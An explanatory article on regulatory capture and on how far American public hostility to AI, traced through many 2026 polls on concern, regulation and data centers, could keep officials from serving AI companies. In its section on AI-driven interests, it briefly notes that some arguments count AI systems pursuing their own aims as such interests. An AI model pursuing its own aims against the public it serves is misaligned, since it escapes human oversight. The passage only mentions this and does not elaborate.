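# Public opposition to AI and the capture of decision-makers

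## What does it mean to capture a decision-maker?

Regulatory capture, a term from economics and political science, describes a public body that comes to put a special interest, usually that of the industry it supervises, ahead of the public's. Early scholars studied the American commissions that oversaw railroads and, later, airlines. The worry now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies have the money, technical staff and access to officials needed for influence, while most Americans tell pollsters they distrust the technology. Whether that distrust can keep officials from serving the companies depends a good deal on voters and elections, but also on what counts as capture. In the broad sense, a special interest captures a decision-maker when it causes a lasting shift in the decision-maker's choices, away from the public interest and toward its own.

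### From the railroads to Stigler

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", although the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that with age it would come round to the railroads' view of things. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter shows only what a man with a stake in the outcome predicted the commission would do, not what it did. Still, Olney had noticed that a weak regulator can defuse public anger, which is a problem for anyone who relies on that anger to bring change.

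Stigler (1971), an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the theory its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and companies can't, so industries turn to it for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products and fixed prices. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

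Stigler thought voters put up with this mostly because they do not know about it. He estimated that the quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, and thought voters would have rejected them in a direct, informed vote. But people vote rarely, and on all issues at once, and studying oil quotas would take any one voter more effort than the knowledge is worth. The oil companies study the quotas closely. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that a compact group of producers organizes more easily than a scattered mass of consumers. A legislator who refuses favors to ten large industries can expect all ten to work for a more obliging successor, and the people who dislike each favor will not add up to a majority that re-elects him.

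Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated the two for half a century. The article also overstates its case. Sam Peltzman, who had extended the theory in the 1970s, later defended a less absolute version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. In that version, rules can do good on balance and still favor big firms. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove out many of the smaller ones.

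### How to tell capture from agreement

Stigler inferred the purpose of a law from its winners. Nearly every policy has winners, so on that method a determined investigator will nearly always find capture. Carpenter and Moss, a political scientist and a historian at Harvard, ask for more. On their definition, capture directs regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore show:

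- what the public interest was, stated so that evidence could prove the statement wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and toward the special interest;
- that the interest acted on purpose to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

If a governor vetoes a bill on safety testing for AI after AI companies have donated to her campaign, it looks bad but does little to show that they captured her. Her accuser has to argue that the tests would have done more good than harm, that she repeatedly turned against such rules, and that the companies' money or threats made her do so. If she had opposed rules of this kind for twenty years before she met anyone from an AI company, the companies did not capture her, because she already agreed with them.

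Or suppose that an engineer from one of the companies persuades her that the tests measure nothing. If he is right, the change in policy serves both the company and the public, and there is no capture. Officials learn from honest persuasion, and lobbying is often just organized persuasion. It becomes part of the case for capture when it repeatedly turns decisions against the public interest. A harder case is what Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's outlook and sincerely believe that they are serving everyone. Here too, Carpenter and Moss would want proof that the public was harmed and that the firms set out to produce this effect.

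Famous claims of capture have turned out to lack evidence when examined this way. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the incumbent stations, which stood to gain from scarcity. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, report that there is essentially no evidence for this and that every major group with a stake, including listeners, had supported the decision. They also warn against treating an agency's reliance on industry for information as evidence of capture. When a subject is complex, that reliance may serve the public better than either a ban or no rules at all.

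Some scholars fear "information capture" in AI regulation, in which firms gain control of a decision by flooding the regulator with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 written comments from organizations and individuals to US federal agencies on 40 possible AI rules and requests for information. It found little support for the idea that firms capture agencies through comments alone. Relative to the length of their comments, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study did not measure what the agencies then decided, and its review of earlier research includes findings that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. It therefore weakens the case for capture through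 comments but has little bearing on other accounts of how capture works in AI policy.

The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. Carpenter and Moss mention two candidates, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, and do not pick between them. In a restatement for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a third, the aims of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An opinion poll is evidence about the public interest, sometimes good evidence, but it meets none of these definitions, and a majority can be wrong about what a rule would do. If capture meant defying the polls, the claim that hostile voters can prevent it would be nearly true by definition.

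Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter write the benefits of a regulation as B, its costs as K, and the loss from capture as C. The regulation is worth having if B − K − C is at or above some cutoff, η. Suppose the cutoff is zero, the benefits are 10 and the costs are 4. If capture causes a loss of 2, the public is still 4 better off than with no regulation, and they call the capture weak. If the loss is 7, the public is 1 worse off than with no regulation, and the capture is strong. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

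Stigler had in mind industries that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think that in recent decades firms have more often wanted less regulation, and they call success in this "corrosive capture". This kind of capture probably matters more for AI, where many of the disputed rules do not yet exist. It is also harder to prove, because a law that was never passed leaves few traces, and its absence could just as well be due to inertia, honest doubt or lack of time. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. Even airline regulation before deregulation, which they consider the closest thing to a full demonstration, lacks full proof that the airlines caused the harm. Most accusations of capture in AI policy will probably be plausible but unproven, and people should word them that way.

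### AI-driven interests and the people who decide

The special interests here are the companies, investors and officials who gain when AI spreads. They include the firms that build the models, chipmakers, the owners of data centers (buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems), employers who hope to cut their wage bills, and perhaps a mayor who wants the tax revenue. In some arguments they also include AI systems that pursue their own aims. "AI-driven interests" is a label for all of these, but they do not always want the same thing. For example, an established developer might welcome an expensive licensing scheme that a start-up could not survive.

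*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, describes public anxiety as a source of demands for AI regulation. It also lists rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the firms, and concentrated resources as features that make a sector prone to capture. AI has all three, so the agencies in charge of the rules that worried voters ask for may be unusually easy to capture.

Opponents of AI include organized interests too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established groups whose income AI threatens. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that labor unions and activists, like companies, can capture policy. If a lawyers' association won a ban on AI legal advice that would have helped people who cannot afford a lawyer, the ban might be a case of capture even if it were popular.

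A key decision-maker is anyone whose choice can permit, fund, restrict or stop the deployment of AI. In the federal government, Congress makes the laws, the president and agencies carry them out and fill in the detail, and the courts interpret them. Tran and colleagues cite research that links deadlock in Congress to presidents' growing use of executive orders and agency rules, which moves decisions toward people whom voters can influence only through a presidential election. State legislators and governors also make many decisions, and county boards and city councils often decide whether a data center gets a permit. Company directors are decision-makers too, but "capture" describes them poorly because their job is to serve the company. The word fits better when a director also has a formal duty to the public.

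### From hostility to a binding decision

For public hostility to keep such people honest, several things have to happen in turn:

1. People are hostile to AI, or to some use of it.
2. The issue weighs with them when they vote or act.
3. They organize.
4. They can punish a particular decision-maker.
5. The decision that results binds the companies.

Hostility to AI may fade as people find uses for it. People may also be hostile for different reasons. An illustrator whose work went into a training set, a retiree with a higher electricity bill and a student who fears human extinction can all give a pollster the same answer, but no single law would satisfy all three.

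Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people, as distinct from which side they favor. A voter can dislike AI and still choose a candidate on the price of food. Stigler, though pessimistic, thought that the political system carries out "all strongly felt preferences of majorities" and disregards weaker ones. On his theory, a majority hostile to an industry will lose if it barely cares but should win if it cares a great deal. There is some evidence that salience also affects how agencies enforce the law. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine-safety enforcement in which public attention and changes of political leadership influenced what the inspectorate did, beyond the mining industry's own influence.

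Organizing takes time and money, and people who stay home benefit from a victory as much as those who went to the meetings. A company with billions at stake can more easily get people to do the work. Forms of organizing that take little effort may not achieve much. Tran and colleagues left mass-comment campaigns out of their sample because earlier work had found that such comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

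The public can punish an official only if the official has something to lose and the public knows whom to blame. Federal judges serve for life, and agency staff answer to their superiors. A legislator can hide a favor to the industry in a thousand-page bill, and if both candidates for a seat hold the same position on AI, a voter who disagrees has no alternative. The industry can also punish officials, so they weigh its threats against the public's.

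A decision can also fail to constrain a company. A court may strike it down, or the company may build in the next county. Federal law may preempt, or override, state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, which Carpenter and Moss offer as a plausible case of corrosive capture. Or the public may get a regulator that does little, as Olney had recommended.

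The sequence is more fragile in some places than in others. A veto point is a stage at which one body can stop a decision, such as a county board that must grant a permit before a data center can be built. The neighbors know and care about the project, can fill the meeting room, and will see the board members' names on a ballot. Opponents will probably succeed more often there than in Congress, where they have to win several votes in a row.

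### Would a backlash slow AI down?

People who worry about advanced AI have argued over this for several years, mostly online. The most optimistic expect a moral backlash that makes work on AI shameful. They expect the triggers to be job losses, especially among educated professionals with the time and skill to campaign, and sexual and violent uses of AI. Researchers, who have other well-paid careers open to them, would leave a field that embarrassed their families. Investors would sell their shares, and banks, landlords and law firms would refuse to deal with AI companies. Legislation would then be easy to pass, much as revulsion at gas in the First World War made it easier to ban chemical weapons.

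If this is right, much of the sequence above is unnecessary, because once the engineers have resigned, nobody has to punish a senator. But it requires intense stigma against a product that many people use themselves. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot probably won't shun a neighbor who programs one. Stigma can also fade, as it did with cannabis.

A more modest argument is that public dislike of AI creates friction. It makes it safer for people who already have leverage, such as journalists and whistleblowers, to use it. It pushes companies into promises that activists and investors can later hold them to, even if the promises began as public relations. It also makes each new step slower and riskier, since any prosecutor or council member might decide to campaign against AI. On this view, public opinion is better at slowing or blocking changes than at directing them. Proponents cite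 public resistance to repealing the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, as one precedent, but concede that the obstacle is the low priority the public gives to AI.

The doubters reply that governments and companies tolerate disapproval when the potential gains are large enough. AI could bring profit and military strength, and some leaders may see it as their one chance to revive a stagnant economy or stay ahead of China. Public disapproval, they say, would not have stopped the Manhattan Project. Others fear that a backlash would backfire because crude attacks on AI could lead people to defend it, or because the subject could become partisan, with people supporting AI because their political opponents are against it.

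Those who hope public opposition will lead to a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, expect it to work through legislators. Worried legislators would see from public concern that they can speak up, discover how many colleagues agree with them, and then act. Few expect polls alone to be enough. Some add that "stop" is a better demand than "regulate" because it takes less skill to carry out and leaves less room for a regulator that exists only on paper.

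The two sides disagree most about what officials privately want. If many legislators are already uneasy about AI, modest pressure might be enough to move them. If they believe their power depends on AI, voters would have to frighten them more than the prospect of losing it does, which is much harder. The claim that legislators are uneasy rests largely on the impressions of campaigners who have visited congressional offices, and those impressions are not a random sample of legislators' views.

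## How hostile is the public to AI?

Voters' feelings about AI are much easier to measure than legislators' private ones, and pollsters have measured them many times. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains one of the longest series. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel "more concerned than excited", more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the percentage who felt more concerned. For the latest figures, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026.

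| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Public concern about AI jumped in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. Overall concern has hardly changed since, though adults under 30 have become much more worried and people between 50 and 64 less so. Excitement has fallen in every age group, and only 9% of adults are now more excited than concerned.

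### Four in ten, or a majority?

About 40% of Americans are negative about AI in polls that let them answer that it does equal amounts of good and harm. In *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew study, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February how AI would affect society over the next 20 years. 40% expected a negative effect, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mixture. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University released in July, 39% thought AI does more harm than good and 9% thought it does more good than harm. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reported that 39% of the 1,320 adults it surveyed between June 16 and July 19 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years.

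When polls offer no middle answer, a majority gives the negative one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on March 19–23, in which 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% said it would do more good than harm. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society; 57% chose bad.

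These questions differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it seems that about four in ten Americans have a settled low opinion of AI and another 15% or so side against it if they have to choose. Politicians probably can't rely on the second group as firm opponents of AI.

Whether hostility is still growing also depends on the question. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55% in a year, but the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so some of the rise may be people making up their minds. Bentley and Gallup's figure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in late winter and again in summer and found no significant change in the impact they expected. Fear for jobs has grown more consistently. Pew found that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of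 jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Quinnipiac's similar figure rose from 56% to 70% in a year.

### The young, the parties and the users

Opinion has shifted most among young adults. In the Bentley–Gallup survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 said that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The share who had no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year. Yet young people are also among the heaviest users of AI, which suggests that familiarity does not necessarily make people like it. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT.

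AI use has grown among adults generally. The same Pew study found that 49% of adults now use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed its question in between. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on an online survey of 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026, reports a larger increase, with 72% having used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. In Annenberg's survey, however, the share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16% between its two waves.

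People who use AI think better of it than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact and 9% expected a positive one, while heavy users split evenly at 29% each. This does not prove that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who already like it are more likely to use it. Even among heavy users, 63% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the figure for everyone. Some daily users may not have had much choice about using it, as 31% of employed adults told Rutgers that their job requires AI.

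People also view AI's effect on their own lives more favorably than its effect on society. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 50% said that AI was good for them personally, although a majority thought it was bad for society. Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned about losing their own job to it. This gap could limit how strongly people oppose AI, at least until job losses affect them.

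Party differences have opened up quickly. In 2024, about 60% of both Republicans and Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figure was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. In the meantime, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to Donald Trump, a Republican who has pushed for fast AI development, so many of these answers probably reflect opinions of him.

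Democrats and Republicans are closer on regulation itself. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. AI has therefore become partly partisan, as some feared, but more over whom to trust than over whether to have rules. In the ABC poll, 49% of people trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. Many voters who want to punish someone over AI may therefore not know which party to vote against.

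### Worry, anger, distrust, rules and a pause

A person can be worried about AI without being angry, or distrust AI companies and still prefer that the government stay out of it. Headlines often treat all negative opinions of AI as the same, but officials would have reason to react differently to each.

Worry about AI is common and often mild. Quinnipiac found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, but only 38% were very concerned. In the Rutgers survey, half of respondents said they were worried.

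Fewer people are angry, but their number is growing. Rutgers found that 30% were angry in the summer of 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. Its respondents came from a commercial online panel, with quotas to match the population. Such samples can miss people who never join panels, so the increase is probably more reliable than the level. Angry people seem more likely than worried people to spend an evening at a county board meeting, so this may be the most useful figure for organizers.

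Distrust of companies is broad but has not grown much overall. In both of Pew's surveys, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in them, because shifts within the parties canceled out. Bentley and Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. Quinnipiac came closest to asking about capture. It asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, and 5% said yes and 47% said no, but 46% didn't know enough to say.

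More people support regulation than report any of these feelings except mild concern. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and Annenberg and ABC both found about two-thirds. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of the risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. Support for regulation seems to fall somewhat when the question includes a reason to oppose it, but most people still favor it.

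However, 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Most Americans thus want rules from a body that they expect to do the job badly. The polls can't show whether a nominal regulator of the kind Olney recommended would satisfy them for a while, or whether their low expectations would make them suspicious of it from the start.

In an October poll of 1,000 registered voters for CNBC, 52% wanted the development of advanced AI paused until Congress adopts safety rules, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Another 32% wanted development to continue so that the country would not fall behind China. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, only 27% favored the pause. Such a pause is much less than a ban, because Congress could end it by passing a law. A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*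 (2026) concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

The share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly hardly depends on a poll's wording. Pew, which offered "not sure" as an answer, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly. In October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found 64%, 27% and 8% respectively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

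### What people are told about data centers

Questions about data centers give less stable results. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building one in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). Gallup modeled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant in the same survey, and opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63%.

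But a Politico poll from only a month earlier found that supporters of a local data center outnumbered opponents by 37% to 28% (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). Support dropped to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to respondents' energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50.

The next table compares polls on local data centers. The last column leaves out everyone who gave a neutral answer or none.

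| Poll | Date in 2026 | Against | For | Against, among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico, in Draeger | by February | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first wave | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March | 71% | about 25% | about 74% |
| Quinnipiac University | March | 65% | 24% | 73% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second wave | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
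| CNBC, in UA.News (within 10 miles of home) | October | 63% | 13% | 83% |

In March, Gallup and Annenberg found nearly the same level of opposition among people who took a side. Their overall figures differ, at 71% and 49%, because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the data center, and 30% did. Politico's result is still an outlier in the last column, so neutral answers do not explain it. The difference could come from its sample, its date or the questions asked earlier in the survey.

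The effect of the electricity bill is better evidence because it comes from within one poll. It suggests that much of the early support was shallow, and that $60 a year removed over a third of it. Companies could perhaps win back some of that support if people believed their promises to pay for their own power.

Hostility to data centers is also partly separate from hostility to AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, research analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. pointed out that opposition had grown by 12 points in a few months while views about AI's impact and regulation had not changed. Heavy AI users opposed local data centers almost as often as non-users (60% versus 64%).

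People also object to data centers outside their own community. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, compared with 72% who opposed one in their own community. If most opponents only wanted the buildings to go somewhere else, the gap should be much wider.

### How much do people care?

Pollsters measure salience with questions that people answer in their own words. Every month Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In February 2026, 29% named the government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026). AI was not among the leading answers. In September, 31% named some kind of economic problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

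AI looks far more important when a poll question mentions it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, as did most adults of growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. These ratings don't show which goal would decide a person's vote. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports the NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters in November called data centers and AI a crucial or major factor in their choice, but that result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

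Prompting people with an issue inflates the share who say it matters, because they don't have to recall it themselves and can agree to several issues without ranking them. Polls on data centers show how large the effect can be. Quinnipiac read opponents a list of three possible reasons, and 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Only 10% singled out utility costs, while 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% the quality of life and 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Even if the 10% is a share of all 1,000 people, and not just of the 65% who were opposed, it would be only about 15% of opponents, compared with 72% in the Quinnipiac poll.

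Open questions, by contrast, understate the salience of AI because people give the first answer that comes to mind. A truck driver who fears that software will replace him may just say "jobs" or "the economy" and be counted as worried about the economy, even though a candidate who promised to restrict self-driving trucks might well get his vote. The true salience of AI therefore lies somewhere between the results of the two kinds of question. In early 2026, it was probably low nationally and much higher wherever a company wanted to build a data center.

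In two polls, strong feelings about AI and data centers were mostly negative. In Annenberg's summer wave, 44% of adults strongly opposed a data center in their area and only 5% strongly supported one. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. People don't always vote on their strong feelings, but a legislator who sides with the companies can't expect many enthusiasts to make up for the people she angers.

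### Other countries, and people at the top

Like Americans, people in other countries have worries other than AI. Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries a similar open question between March and October 2025. The most common concerns worldwide were the economy, work, governance and safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Americans most often named politics, which came first in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

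The best recent comparison of attitudes to AI rules is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On average, respondents in every country agreed that AI requires regulation, most strongly in China, the United Kingdom and the United States and least in India and South Africa.

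Lundgren and Tallberg then showed people pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. The regulations varied randomly and independently in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Safety had the largest effect. People chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first (about 56% against 44%). The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

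The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in these two countries may care more about growth driven by technology. Yet China was also among the countries where support for regulation was highest, so polls elsewhere that find support for regulation don't necessarily show hostility to AI. People can want the government to control AI because they are keen on it and want it managed well. In Brazil, respondents slightly preferred that technology companies regulate themselves.

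None of these surveys sampled AI experts or officials as separate groups. Some leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models have called for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times, so not all experts are relaxed. In Quinnipiac's poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, at 50%, but people who feel well informed are a poor substitute for experts. When Rutgers asked respondents to judge 12 statements about AI true or false, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for all respondents, even though 82% of daily users claimed to understand the basics.

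Income and education give a better hint of what officials think. Quinnipiac found that 52% of people in households with incomes above $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those in households with incomes below $50,000. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who were highly educated, had high incomes and held managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than the others did, and was more in favor of putting the government in charge rather than companies.

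Legislators and senior regulators mostly belong to that elite. If they share its views, many of them will be keener on innovation than the public is, even before anyone lobbies them. Some of the gap between AI policy and public opinion would then come from honest disagreement rather than capture.

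## When does public opinion defeat organized interests?

If many officials lean toward the companies before anyone lobbies them, the public starts at a disadvantage, and the difficulty of organizing adds to it. Mancur Olson, the economist whose work Stigler drew on, explained this difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a state gives data centers a tax break that costs each of its 5 million households $20 a year and is worth $100 million a year to five companies. Each company has about $20 million a year at stake and will gladly pay for lobbyists. A household that spends an evening writing to its legislator has spent time worth more than $20, and its letter will hardly affect the result. If other people defeat the tax break, the household saves $20 even if it did nothing. Olson concluded that large groups usually fail to organize, even when all their members agree,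 unless members are forced to take part or get a separate reward for doing so. A farmers' association, for example, might attract members by selling them cheap insurance.

Industries lose to consumers more often than this implies when taken literally. In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed laws on car safety and clean air over the objections of powerful companies. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which sorts policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on many people or on a few. The AI illustrations in the table are not Wilson's.

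| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name for it | Possible AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A general tax to pay for AI tutors in every school |
| A few | Many | Client politics | A tax break for data centers |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety tests at the developers' expense |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Fees that AI companies owe to publishers |

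An industry is most likely to get its way in client politics, the situation Olson described. In entrepreneurial politics, the industry still has the stronger motive to fight, so the public's side needs a legislator, journalist or campaigner to champion the issue. Ralph Nader did this with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his 1965 book about dangerous cars, and Congress passed a car-safety law the next year. Such victories can be short-lived, because the campaigner moves on while the industry continues to deal regularly with the agency set up to regulate it.

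Rules for AI developers are mostly a case of entrepreneurial politics. A fight over one data center is closer to interest-group politics. The noise and construction affect perhaps a few hundred households that each have a lot to lose, so those households have almost as much reason to organize as the company does.

### Does policy follow the middle or the rich?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page 2014), the best-known test of who wins in American politics, found almost no role for ordinary citizens. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution, whom they called average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 prominent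 interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years. The table shows how strongly policy change was associated with support from average citizens, economic elites and interest groups, first separately and then together in one model. The coefficients are taken from *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015), which reprints them.

| Group | Alone | All three together |
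| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens appear to influence policy when their preferences are modeled alone, but that this influence almost disappears once the model includes economic elites and interest groups. They concluded that average citizens get the policies they want only because elites also want them. If they are right, majority hostility to AI will achieve little unless well-off people share it.

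It is hard to tell whether policy follows average citizens or these elites, because the two groups want nearly the same things. Across the questions, the correlation between their levels of support was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir ran simulations in which average citizens had substantial influence by design, and reported that Gilens and Page's method often missed it. But he kept only about 5% of his simulated datasets, those in which the simple relationships resembled the real ones, and this made low estimates much more common. He also converted the outcomes to yes or no, which shrank the estimates. With both steps removed, the method missed the influence less than 1% of the time, so the simulations give little reason to doubt the original result.

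Bashir's simple count is more useful. The middle and the affluent took opposite sides on only 185 of the questions, and the middle got its way on 47% of these. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reconsidered the same claim. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that opposes limits on political spending, it found that the rich and the middle agree about 90% of the time and that the rich win 53% of the disagreements. The rich therefore win only slightly more often than the middle, which is far from domination. This doesn't add much to Bashir's count, though, because if the middle wins 47% of the disagreements, the rich win the other 53%.

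The count also somewhat overstates the middle's influence. Bashir notes that when the two groups disagreed, the middle more often preferred to leave things as they were, and most proposals fail whoever supports them. In the whole dataset, 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes took place, or one in three. If the middle wanted no change in 60% of the disagreements, and one proposal in three passed regardless of what anyone thought, the middle would win about 53% of the time without any influence (60% × 2/3 + 40% × 1/3). Its actual 47% is consistent with some advantage for the affluent, or for others who want the same things.

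In 2015, Gilens and Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, debated how much this advantage matters in practice. Enns had argued that the middle gets roughly the policies it would get if politicians listened to it, because its preferences rise and fall with those of the affluent. Gilens countered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. That is a small number, but a count of outcomes gives a major tax law the same weight as a minor one.

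A newer objection concerns an earlier method of Gilens's, which looked only at proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. By this method, policy appeared to respond to the affluent and not at all to the poor. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data. The invented figures below show how.

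| Support among the poor | Chance of passing if the affluent are keener | Chance of passing if the poor are keener | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 35% | no such proposals | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | no such proposals | 35% | 35% |

In both middle columns, a proposal is more likely to pass when more of the poor support it. In the last column, their support seems to make no difference, because proposals that the affluent like better pass more often and also tend to have less support among the poor.

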